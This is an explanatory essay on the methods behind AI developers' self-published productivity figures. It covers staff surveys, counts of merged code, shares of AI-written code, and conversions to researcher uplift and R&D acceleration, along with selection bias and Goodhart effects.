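# How far to trust AI developers' own studies of their productivity

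## What AI developers publish about their own productivity

Staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now hand a good deal of their programming to the kind of AI model they are trying to improve. All three companies have published figures on how much they do this. Most of the figures come from self-published studies, meaning studies of a developer's own staff that the developer designs, runs and releases itself.

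CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. An exception came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reported on about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR found that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself was much of the reason. METR also thought Anthropic's own public report from August had understated the acceleration. Self-published figures may therefore err on the low side as well as the high side, and a reader usually cannot tell which, or by how much.

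### The kinds of evidence

The simplest method is to ask people. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work and put their productivity gain at 50%. Anthropic published the results in December. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done by anyone, which makes it harder to interpret the gain as "productivity". Such surveys can also rely on recall. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for its staff, for example, includes a question about the share of a person's work that involved AI tools twelve months earlier, in bands of twenty percentage points, which most people could answer only from memory.

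Developers also poll staff for the documents that accompany a model, including system cards, which describe a new model and its tests, and risk reports, which assess whether the developer's models could cause a catastrophe. In one such poll, in March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then a new model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic described the method in a system card and repeated the result in June in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that develop their successors. Anthropic added in the essay that the true gain was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

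Companies can count code instead of asking engineers how productive they are. An engineer proposes a finished change to a program as a "pull request", and after colleagues review it, someone merges it into the shared codebase. Software records every merge, so merged requests and lines of code are easy to count. Using this method, Anthropic found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

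Developers also publish the share of their code that AI wrote, which depends on what code is counted. Anthropic's June figure, over 80%, covers lines merged into production. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code, so both figures can be right. The lower figure is also conservative, since the remainder includes code that other software generated and no human typed. For Google, the figure in circulation is 50% of new code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a March paper on how to track the use of AI in AI research and development (R&D), cites it from Alphabet, Google's parent company.

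Since September 2026, AI developers have tried to measure research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the R&D AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out many steps by themselves, such as writing and running code), and what the labs use their computing power for. On the first measure, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's R&D work, up from 1% in March, on a scale that the nonprofit Epoch AI developed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). AI collaborated with humans on more than 90% of the research work, and Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work measured.

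The 26% figure is the share of work that Claude leads, so it doesn't by itself show how much faster the work gets done. If that share took staff no time and everything else stayed the same, a job that used to take 100 hours would take 74, which is about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be lower, because staff still spend some time on the work Claude leads, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. The rise from 1% in five or six months is perhaps more informative, provided that Anthropic sorted the work the same way in both periods.

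OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) compares the running time of the company's coding agents with the working time of its research staff. In mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. This ratio measures effort rather than results, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its metrics in general. It also reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly notes that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

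Executives' remarks are often repeated most widely and have the least method behind them. Chan and colleagues collect several, including one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that some of the strongest engineers he has met are "handing over almost all their coding to AI". Such a remark may be accurate, but readers can't check it because it has no sample and doesn't define its terms.

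The main figures of 2025 and 2026 look like this side by side:

| Published | Developer and source | Headline | Kind of evidence | Quantity counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anthropic, in The AI Report | 50% gain | Survey of 132 staff | Employees' own estimates of their productivity gain |
| By March 2026 | Google, in Chan and colleagues | 50% | Company statement | Share of new code that AI generated |
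| June 2026 | Anthropic | About 4 times | Poll of 130 research staff | Estimated output with Mythos Preview against output without AI |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Code records | Share of merged lines attributable to Claude |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 8 times | Code records | Lines merged per engineer per day, against 2024 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, in its risk report | Low catastrophic risk | Company's judgement | Acceleration of R&D, set against an early-warning threshold |
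| September 2026 | OpenAI, in OpenAI's post | 3.1 to 1 | Usage records | Agent workdays per human workday |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, in Reuters | 26% | Classification of R&D work | Share of the work that Claude "leads" |

Each row measures something different, so "50%", "8 times" and "26%" don't form a trend.

### Who relies on the figures

Forecasters use AI developers' published productivity figures to estimate how soon AI might speed up its own development. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold code figure to estimate how much AI multiplies the output of Anthropic's researchers, and noted that others at METR disagree. Because the companies publish so few numbers, a whole forecast can depend on a single count.

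Safety teams have a more immediate need for these measurements. A developer may decide in advance how much its research must accelerate before it treats the risk as more serious, and it then has to measure whether that has happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When a developer is that close to a threshold, a modest error in a staff poll could change its conclusion about whether the threshold has been crossed. Chan and colleagues point out that companies also need to know whether human review is keeping up with what AI produces, and that policymakers need this kind of data to decide what developers should have to report.

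Investors read these figures as news about a business. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the June figures appeared a week after Anthropic filed confidential papers for its stock-market listing. Customers also have a reason to read them, because these companies sell the coding tools their own engineers use. A bank deciding whether to buy Claude Code might expect results like Anthropic's, although its programmers, old software and rules for approving changes may have little in common with an AI laboratory's.

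AI developers also publish data about their customers for labour economists who want to know how AI affects output per worker. In a January edition of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025 to measure such things as the complexity of tasks and how often Claude succeeds at them. The transcripts cover a far wider range of people than Anthropic's staff, but they only record what users did with Claude. Economists have to make assumptions to estimate what the same people would have produced without it.

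### The basic ideas, in one example

That last difficulty applies to nearly every figure in the table. Suppose a firm has 40 programmers who each fixed 10 bugs a month in the spring. In the summer it buys an AI assistant for all of them. By autumn the average is 15, and the firm announces a 50% gain.

The firm has compared autumn with spring, but it needs to compare autumn with the *counterfactual*, the number of bugs that these programmers would have fixed in the autumn without the assistant. Nobody can observe that number. Perhaps the firm also replaced a slow testing system over the summer, and the programmers would have fixed 12 bugs with that change alone. In that case the assistant helped them fix 3 more, a gain of 25%.

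To estimate the counterfactual, the firm could have given the assistant to 20 programmers and left the other 20 without it as a *control group*. Both groups would have had the new testing system, so comparing them in the same month would have removed that system's effect.

If a firm asks for volunteers to use the assistant, the keenest programmers may come forward, and they may already be the fastest. Suppose the volunteers would have fixed 14 bugs unaided and the other programmers 10. With the assistant, the volunteers fix 15. The firm compares 15 with 10 and again finds a gain of 50%, although the assistant raised the volunteers' output by only one fix, or 7%. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people observed are not a fair sample. It can also arise from the choice of tasks, if staff use the assistant only on easy bugs, or from the choice of results, if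 the firm publishes only its best month.

A *randomised trial* deals with the volunteers by letting chance decide, for instance with a coin toss for each programmer. Fast and slow people then tend to land in both groups alike. Imagine that the firm does this and gets averages of 15 and 12, a difference of 3. Luck still plays a part, since 20 people is not many and one group may have drawn a few more fast workers. A *confidence interval* expresses how large that part could be. If programmers' monthly totals have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 4 bugs, the usual 95% interval is

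3 ± 2.02 × 4 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 3 ± 2.6,

or from about 0.4 to 5.6 extra bugs. The method that yields this range would capture the true difference in about 95 of every 100 such trials. Against a base of 12, the firm's result is compatible with a gain of about 4% and also with one of about 46%. A trial with a hundred times as many programmers would narrow the interval to a tenth of its width. Extra people would do nothing, however, to repair a study that had relied on volunteers, because the interval covers luck and leaves bias alone.

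A firm can measure productivity by asking its programmers how much more they get done (*self-report*) or by reading the log that its bug tracker keeps automatically (*telemetry*). Faulty memory and enthusiasm don't affect the log, but its results depend on what somebody set it up to count. If programmers with an AI assistant start to file one repair as two, the log will show a gain even though the software is no better.

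None of the headline figures above comes from a randomised trial. The code counts compare one year with another, as the firm compared spring with autumn. The March poll addressed the counterfactual, but only by asking 130 people to imagine it.

It is sensible to check first what a new figure measures, because if a reader cares about useful software and the developer counted lines of code, later refinements won't help. The next things to check are whom the developer measured, what comparison it made, and how much of the result depends on what its staff say, followed by what the developer withheld and what it stood to gain. These checks are worth making before asking how far the figure should change anyone's estimate, or what sort of study and outside access would have made it easier to believe.

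## Establish which quantity the figure measures

Published figures on AI and productivity mostly measure one of five things. The *speed gain* on a task is how many times faster someone does it with AI than without. The *volume of code* is a count of lines or merged pull requests. The *share of work done by AI* is the percentage of the code, or of a list of tasks, that AI completes. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, including work other than coding. *R&D acceleration* is how many times faster a developer's models improve than they did in an earlier period, whatever the cause.

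Forecasters and safety teams mostly want to know researcher uplift or R&D acceleration, but developers mostly publish speed gains, volumes and shares, which are easier to count. Many readers then assume that the published figure equals the uplift or acceleration. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that its engineers had each produced over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. It added that this figure measured volume and did not mean an equal gain in productivity. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports both statements, but its headline ends "with productivity 45 times higher".

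### Speed, volume and share

A large speed gain can produce a much smaller gain in useful output, because people change what they work on when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now finishes four of each.

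The engineer's speed gain on pull requests is 5 times. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a gain of 1.67 times. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 3 times. The gain in value lies between 1.67 and 3, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. METR treats value as the square root of documents times pull requests, which gives a gain of 2.24 times. All four figures are correct for the same engineer on the same day, but they measure different quantities.

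The answer of 3 overstates value because it counts every pull request as worth the five hours it would once have taken, and the engineer would never have spent five hours on some of them. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". The ordering (old tasks lowest, value in the middle, new tasks highest) holds if people divide their time sensibly and know where AI helps them, but it can reverse if they don't.

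People's speedup on tasks may be much larger than their gain in productivity. METR (2026) estimated from records of coding sessions in January 2026 that seven of its own technical staff did their AI-assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster, but it treated these figures as a soft upper limit on their productivity gains. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey of a larger group reported bigger gains in speed than in value.

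The volume of code and the share written by AI can both overstate the gain in useful output. Suppose a programmer who writes 100 lines a day by hand continues to do so, but also starts using an AI model to produce 900 lines a day of small scripts and tools for viewing results. The volume of code has risen tenfold, and AI writes 90% of it. If each AI-written line is worth a twentieth of a handwritten one, useful output has risen by 45%.

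In October 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, then, when pressed, that this was true "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote more like 50% of the lines merged across the whole company, though counting one-off scripts would have raised the share. Redwood Research also guessed that even a true 90% would leave engineers less than twice as productive, especially if staff were using AI as much as possible to learn how it works and to try out their own product. A reader objected that good companies review code before merging it, so the gain could be that small only if the quality of merged code had collapsed. The objection is fair about bugs, but reviewers mostly check whether code works, so they can approve a working tool that nobody needed.

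### Anthropic's eightfold figure

The best-known count, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer, is a ratio, so it depends on the baseline and the number of engineers as well as the amount of code.

Anthropic's essay carelessly gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in the introduction and as 2024 in the body, but the inconsistency can't change the result much. Kwa takes the baseline to be 2021 to 2024. Anthropic reports that output per engineer stayed constant over those years, so using any of them gives the same baseline. Including 2025 raises it, because output had reached 2.5 times the old level by that year's last quarter. But even if output had been that high all year, the five-year average would be only 1.3 times the old level, and eight times that average would be about ten times the 2024 level.

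The denominator is the number of "active contributors", meaning everyone who authored a change in the previous twelve months. Sales staff who start to code a little therefore pull the average down, and when occasional coders stop, they eventually drop out of the count and the average rises without anyone becoming more productive. Kwa doubts this has mattered much.

Anthropic also writes of "the typical engineer", whereas Kwa reads the figure as total code divided by total contributors, which is a mean. Suppose ten engineers used to write the same amount of code. If nine of them now write three times as much and the tenth, who runs many agents, writes 53 times as much, the mean has risen eightfold but the typical engineer's output has tripled. The count also doesn't separate research from the rest of the business. If most of the extra code went into products, the figure would be weak evidence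 of how fast the company's research is going.

### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa worked out what eight times as much code would imply for researcher uplift. The analysis uses a *production function*, a formula that turns amounts of input into an amount of output. Kwa starts with the most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. Kwa also assumes that AI gives no help with the other half of the job, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, then

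researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

With β at one half, each doubling of code multiplies output by about 1.41, and a factor of eight is three doublings.

The gain in value, 2.83, can exceed 2 because the researchers' work changes. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that speeding up half of a fixed job can never make the whole job more than twice as fast. With coding eight times faster, the old week's work would go 1.78 times as fast. Kwa's researchers, however, keep coding for half the week and produce eight times as much code, and the extra code is worth something. The gain is therefore 1.78 on the old work, 2.83 in value, and 4.5 on the new work, which matches METR's ordering.

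The result depends heavily on β. Uplift would be 1.87 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. Kwa acknowledges being very unsure about β and fixes it only for simplicity.

The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes a fixed degree to which code can replace other work, and nobody knows whether that assumption suits AI research. Code and other work might be *complements*, like left and right shoes, so that more code is of little use without more of the rest, or they might be *substitutes*, like butter and margarine. Economists express this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is 0 for perfect complements, 1 for Cobb-Douglas, and larger for closer substitutes.

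In Kwa's general model, an eightfold rise in code output implies nearly the same uplift whether σ is 0.5 or 2. If code and other work are complements (σ = 0.5), researchers who can code faster spend fewer hours coding and more on whatever is holding them up. For code output to rise eightfold, coding must then become about 23 times faster, which frees a lot of time for other work, and uplift is 2.75. If they are substitutes (σ = 2), researchers spend 83% of the week coding instead of half. Part of the eightfold rise then comes from longer hours, so coding need be only 4.8 times faster, and uplift is 2.91.

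That the two cases agree so closely is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, and with M for the multiple of code, Kwa derives

change in ln(uplift) ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1).

The bracket is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. Eight is very close to that, and 45 isn't. The top half of this table gives Kwa's results for eight times as much code, and the bottom half comes from putting Anthropic's third-quarter figure into the same equations:

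| Rise in code | σ | Implied speed gain in coding | Share of week spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 8 times | 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 8 times | 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 45 times | 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 45 times | 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 45 times | 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

With 45 times as much code, the model is consistent with almost any productivity gain from large to enormous. The multiple rose from 8 to 45 in a single quarter, and a line of code probably no longer represents the same amount of work as it did in 2024.

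Kwa's argument also depends on researchers dividing their time to get the most research done, because otherwise the amount of code they write doesn't indicate how much that code is worth. If they write more code because coding with AI is fun, or because their managers encourage it, the inference fails for every value of σ.

### How much of the code is real

The reasoning so far assumes that a new line of code is equal to an old one. Kwa first relaxes this assumption by supposing that AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66.

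A larger discount is needed for verbosity, since AI models tend to write more lines than people for the same function. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 randomised trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa calls this figure "sketchy" because the 95% interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57 and the models were older. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of about 2.1 under the Cobb-Douglas formula.

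Some code also has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a web interface for watching agents run and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. If someone chooses to spend an hour on such code, and AI makes that hour 25 times as productive, the result should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code that would have taken as long to write by hand. That minimum is low, but counting lines gives both kinds of code equal weight.

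Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the analysis, combined the two discounts. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff are producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code, "and then the argument falls apart". The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6. Rush finds it plausible that a single researcher has become twice as productive, and objects mainly to revising an estimate so far on the basis of a single metric. Rush has more doubts than Kwa about which population the average covers.

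Kwa answers the verbosity objection by pointing to the timing of the rise in output. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters. For verbosity to explain this rise, the newer models would have to be far wordier than the ones they replaced, and staff who use them haven't noticed much difference. Kwa also points out that the uplift model leaves out AI's help with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

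With β at one half, uplift is above 2 only if real code has risen more than fourfold. The two therefore differ over whether verbose and low-value code together inflate the count by more than a factor of two. Kwa's timing argument is strong against verbosity as the main cause but weak against low-value code, which could easily have grown along with the agents' abilities. Anthropic could settle part of this by taking samples of old and new code from its own records, removing every line it can without changing what the program does, and comparing what is left.

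### From researcher uplift to R&D acceleration

Researchers who work faster still have to wait for computers. AI developers find out whether an idea works by running experiments, so a laboratory whose staff work three times as fast on the same machines won't make progress three times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a conversion in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

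pace of R&D = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how many times faster everyone works, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Multiplying the number of staff by the same factor would help less. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up R&D by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace of R&D would require an uplift of about 3.5. The last column below applies the same conversion to the discounts for verbose and low-value code.

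| Treatment of the eightfold figure | Rise in real code | Researcher uplift | R&D acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts in full | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| New code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's discounts | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds any value from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. At 0.3, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up R&D by a factor of 1.37, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 10. At 0.7, the same uplift of 2.83 speeds up R&D by a factor of 2.07. This uncertainty is about as large as the disagreement between Kwa and Rush, and better counts of code would not reduce it.

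Greenblatt then accounts for computing power, because models also improve when developers train them with more of it, and faster researchers don't speed that up. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. An uplift of 2.83 therefore makes models improve about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the rate would take an uplift of about 5.3. A reader who sees "AI progress has doubled" should check whether the writer means progress in algorithms or the overall improvement in models.

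In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold gain in its staff poll, doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40 times. That implies a labour exponent of around 0.19, well below Greenblatt's range. Either Anthropic thinks labour matters much less than outsiders think it does, or the poll measured something other than researcher uplift. Greenblatt leaned towards the second explanation and put the actual uplift at about 1.55 times.

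R&D acceleration can also rise without AI. Kwa notes that compute is roughly tripling every year, which alone would multiply the pace of research by about 1.6 under Greenblatt's formula. So when METR found that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, it needed a separate argument about how much of the speedup came from AI.

Which quantity a figure measures affects whether a developer has reached a safety threshold. According to TecStudio, Anthropic's policy sets one threshold where AI helps to double the rate of progress through automated research and engineering, and the company distinguishes this from making individual developers twice as productive. Kwa imagines a developer that, after two years, has eight times as much compute and an uplift just over 3.5. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would be going 5.1 times as fast, but it would only just have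 reached a threshold that counts AI's contribution alone.

### What programmers have shipped

Economists outside the AI laboratories have measured how much extra code turns into finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two changed over the following months. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the rise to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install)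 by 30%.

The agents that work alongside a programmer make the best comparison with Anthropic. They raised lines of code by 741%, a factor of 8.4, which is close to Anthropic's factor of eight. Commits rose by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Kwa's formula would convert the factor of 8.4 into an uplift of 2.9, but these developers released 1.2 times as much software.

That doesn't show that Kwa is wrong by the same margin. A release can contain more than it used to, and the economists could judge quality only indirectly. Their figures come from public projects and leave out software that companies keep to themselves. The figures also average each developer's percentage change, and commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by 62% in the most active quarter, whom Anthropic's engineers presumably resemble more. An AI laboratory's main product is a model,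 and counting app releases doesn't measure progress on models. Even so, the economists directly measured a step that Kwa has to assume, and found that most of the gain is lost at that step.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They fit a model to the data for the line-completion tools and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the code that arrives at each stage and the human effort there. By their estimates, if people put in no extra effort, even an unlimited supply of code could raise output at the next stage by no more than about 60%. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

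An elasticity of 0.25 is hard to reconcile with Kwa's argument that σ, the elasticity in Kwa's model, must be at least 0.5. At 0.25, producing eight times as much code would require coding to be about 270 times faster and to take up less than 2% of the working week. The two elasticities differ somewhat, because Kwa's applies to a researcher's whole job and lets people move the time they save to other work, while the economists hold human effort at the later stages fixed. But if code and other work at Anthropic are anywhere near as complementary as 0.25 implies, either its staff are writing much more code than is useful or many of the new lines aren't comparable with the old ones.

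The gain shrinks again when software reaches the public. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to around 100,000 in April 2026. Each month's new apps still collected about the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users have no more attention to give. They expect the gap between writing and shipping software to narrow as agents take over later stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks", which sound like tasks a better model could learn to do.

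### When the count becomes a target

Counts of code become less informative once people try to raise them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose an AI model hands an engineer 400 lines that she could cut to 150 in half an hour. If nobody counts lines, she will do so whenever it is likely to save her colleagues more time than that. But if her managers track lines per engineer, shortening the code also lowers her count by 250, and she may well merge the long version. The count is then higher, but the next person takes longer to understand the code.

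Anthropic states that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes the crudest incentive, but weaker ones remain. Employees know which numbers their company puts in its essays and stock-market filings, and a company that sells a coding agent has good reasons to want its own staff to use it for everything. Redwood Research raised this kind of concern about the 90% share, and that concern applies even if nobody cheated.

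Pressure to produce more code also makes corrections for code length less reliable. The estimate that AI code runs 1.83 times as long comes from developers who had no reason to care about length, so it will be too small for a team that does. A count therefore deserves less trust after a year as a headline figure than when it was first taken from the logs. Anthropic published the eightfold figure in June 2026, and the 45-fold figure covers the three months that followed. There is no evidence that publicity inflated the later figure, but no outsider could rule that out from the total alone.

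Counting merged requests or commits instead of lines reduces the effect of verbose code, but staff can still split one change into several. Demirer and colleagues checked for this among the developers on GitHub and found that the average number of lines per commit hadn't fallen. A company that publishes a count of merged requests could report the same check in one sentence.

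## Check who was measured

A survey of staff at an AI developer such as Anthropic can be decent evidence about that company but poor evidence about programmers elsewhere, such as at a bank. The developer's staff are the right people to ask about the developer, however unusual they are, but the reader needs to know whether those who answered resemble those who didn't. Even if every employee answered, the survey wouldn't show whether programmers at other firms would gain as much from AI.

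### Anthropic's 2025 study

Anthropic's August 2025 survey is a good test case because the company published the questionnaire and an appendix on the study's limitations. According to *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), the company recruited 132 of its engineers and researchers in two ways. It posted the survey in several Slack channels, which brought in 68 responses. It also messaged 207 people, five to ten from each of 20 varied teams on the organisation chart, and 64 of them (31%) responded. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Separately, it used software to analyse 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August 2025.

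On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and recalled using it in 28% a year earlier. They estimated their productivity gain at 50% and recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. More than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Anthropic calls the 14% who reported gains above 100% its "power users".

These 18 or 19 power users have a large effect on the average. Anthropic's questionnaire offered gains in bands of 20 percentage points, with "more than 100%" at the top, and the company doesn't state what number it assigned to the top band. Everyone else averaged about 42% if it counted each power user's gain as 100%, or about 26% if it counted each as 200%.

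Anyone who had joined Anthropic in the past twelve months had to describe a previous job when answering about a year earlier, so part of the rise in AI use from 28% to 59% may reflect a change of employer. Anthropic asked for start dates and could have separated the newcomers, but it didn't publish that breakdown. The questions about the past also covered "Claude/other AI tools", while those about the present covered only Claude, which if anything makes the rise look smaller.

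In the appendix, Anthropic concedes that there is "likely some selection bias", because people with strong opinions about Claude, for or against, may have been more likely to respond. It also concedes that the answers weren't anonymous. The first question asked for the respondent's name, which could influence both who replied and what they wrote. An engineer who finds Claude useless may skip the survey rather than say so under their own name.

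Anthropic doesn't state how many people saw the Slack posts, so there is no response rate for the just over half of the sample recruited that way. It also doesn't state how many engineers and researchers it employed, or give separate results for the two recruitment routes, which would have been an easy check. If the volunteers from Slack had reported much larger gains than the people the team approached directly, that would have suggested that enthusiasts were more likely to volunteer.

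### How enthusiasts shift an average

Imagine a company with 1,000 engineers. AI raises the output of 200 enthusiasts by 80% and the output of the other 800 by 20%, so the average gain is 32%. The company sends everyone a survey, and they all know their own gain exactly. Of the enthusiasts, 60% reply, which makes 120 people. Of the others, 10% reply, which makes 80. The average among those who reply is

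(120 × 80% + 80 × 20%) / 200 = 56%.

Everyone has told the truth, and the survey has still overstated the gain by 24 percentage points.

A general formula gives the size of the error:

error in the average = covariance of the chance of replying and the gain / average chance of replying.

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise together. Here it is 4.8 percentage points, and dividing it by the average chance of replying, 0.2, gives the error of 24 points. If 20% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the others had replied, the covariance would have been zero and the survey would have found the correct 32%, still with 200 replies. A low response rate therefore doesn't by itself show bias, but it makes the error from a given covariance larger.

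One condition for this bias was clearly present at Anthropic, which found that usage and reported gains were "strongly correlated". METR found the same tendency in its survey of 349 technical workers outside the big laboratories. It is less certain that heavy users were also more likely to reply. They may have been more eager to talk about Claude, but someone supervising five agents may have been too busy for a long questionnaire. I expect the bias made the reported gains too high, but the published results can't establish that.

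The survey's average could be far off because 143 people ignored a direct message. Suppose the 64 who replied averaged the reported 50% gain. If the other 143 gained just as much, the average for all 207 is 50%, but if they gained 20%, it is 29%. Anthropic cites a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer as rough support for its survey. That count includes people who never replied, but it has its own comparison problems.

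Anthropic could have reduced the uncertainty with its own usage logs. Suppose that, according to the logs, enthusiasts at the invented company make up 20% of the staff but 60% of the replies. Weighting the two groups by their true shares gives 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, which is the correct 32%. This works only if the people who reply are typical of their group, but it would still have been better than not adjusting the average.

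The transcripts also over-represent heavy users. An engineer who opens 50 sessions a week can supply 50 times as many transcripts as a colleague who opens one, and someone who never uses Claude Code supplies none. Anthropic treats the transcripts as support for the survey, and they show that staff were giving Claude Code harder tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that the average employee had changed that much.

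### When the keenest users are the right sample

Developers sometimes deliberately survey power users. In a post on the forum LessWrong, wunan passes on a complaint that an Anthropic system card reported a median uplift of 2 times among such users, with a mean above 3. The average in the wider survey was 1.5 times. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much power users differ, but the power users' figures don't represent the whole company's experience.

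For a safety assessment, however, power users may be the best people to ask. A company that wants to know whether a model could replace a junior researcher needs to know what skilled users can do with it, and an average over people who barely use it would understate that. In early 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) asked for a larger sample in future, and for a description of what access the respondents had to the model and for how long. The second request matters more here, because 16 people who had worked with the model every day for a month could be more informative than 200 who had tried it for an afternoon.

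Selection can also make AI look less useful than it is. In August 2025 METR began a trial in which developers had to do some of their tasks without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Those who stayed probably had less to gain from AI, so the trial probably understated the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which further changed who was willing to join. It helps to ask how any study's design affects enthusiasts' willingness to take part, since a survey lets them talk about a tool they like while a trial may take it away.

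### How Anthropic's staff differ from other programmers

Even if Anthropic had surveyed every engineer and got honest, accurate answers, a bank that wanted to predict its own productivity gain would have to allow for several differences between itself and Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff get new models and tools early. According to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a set of notes on a podcast interview with the head of Claude Code, employees used the tool for four to five months before its release. Early access makes their gains larger than outsiders' at the same date, but the advantage shrinks once customers get the same product. Early access may not have mattered much in August 2025, when customers could also use the company's best models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. It matters more when a developer reports gains from an unreleased model.

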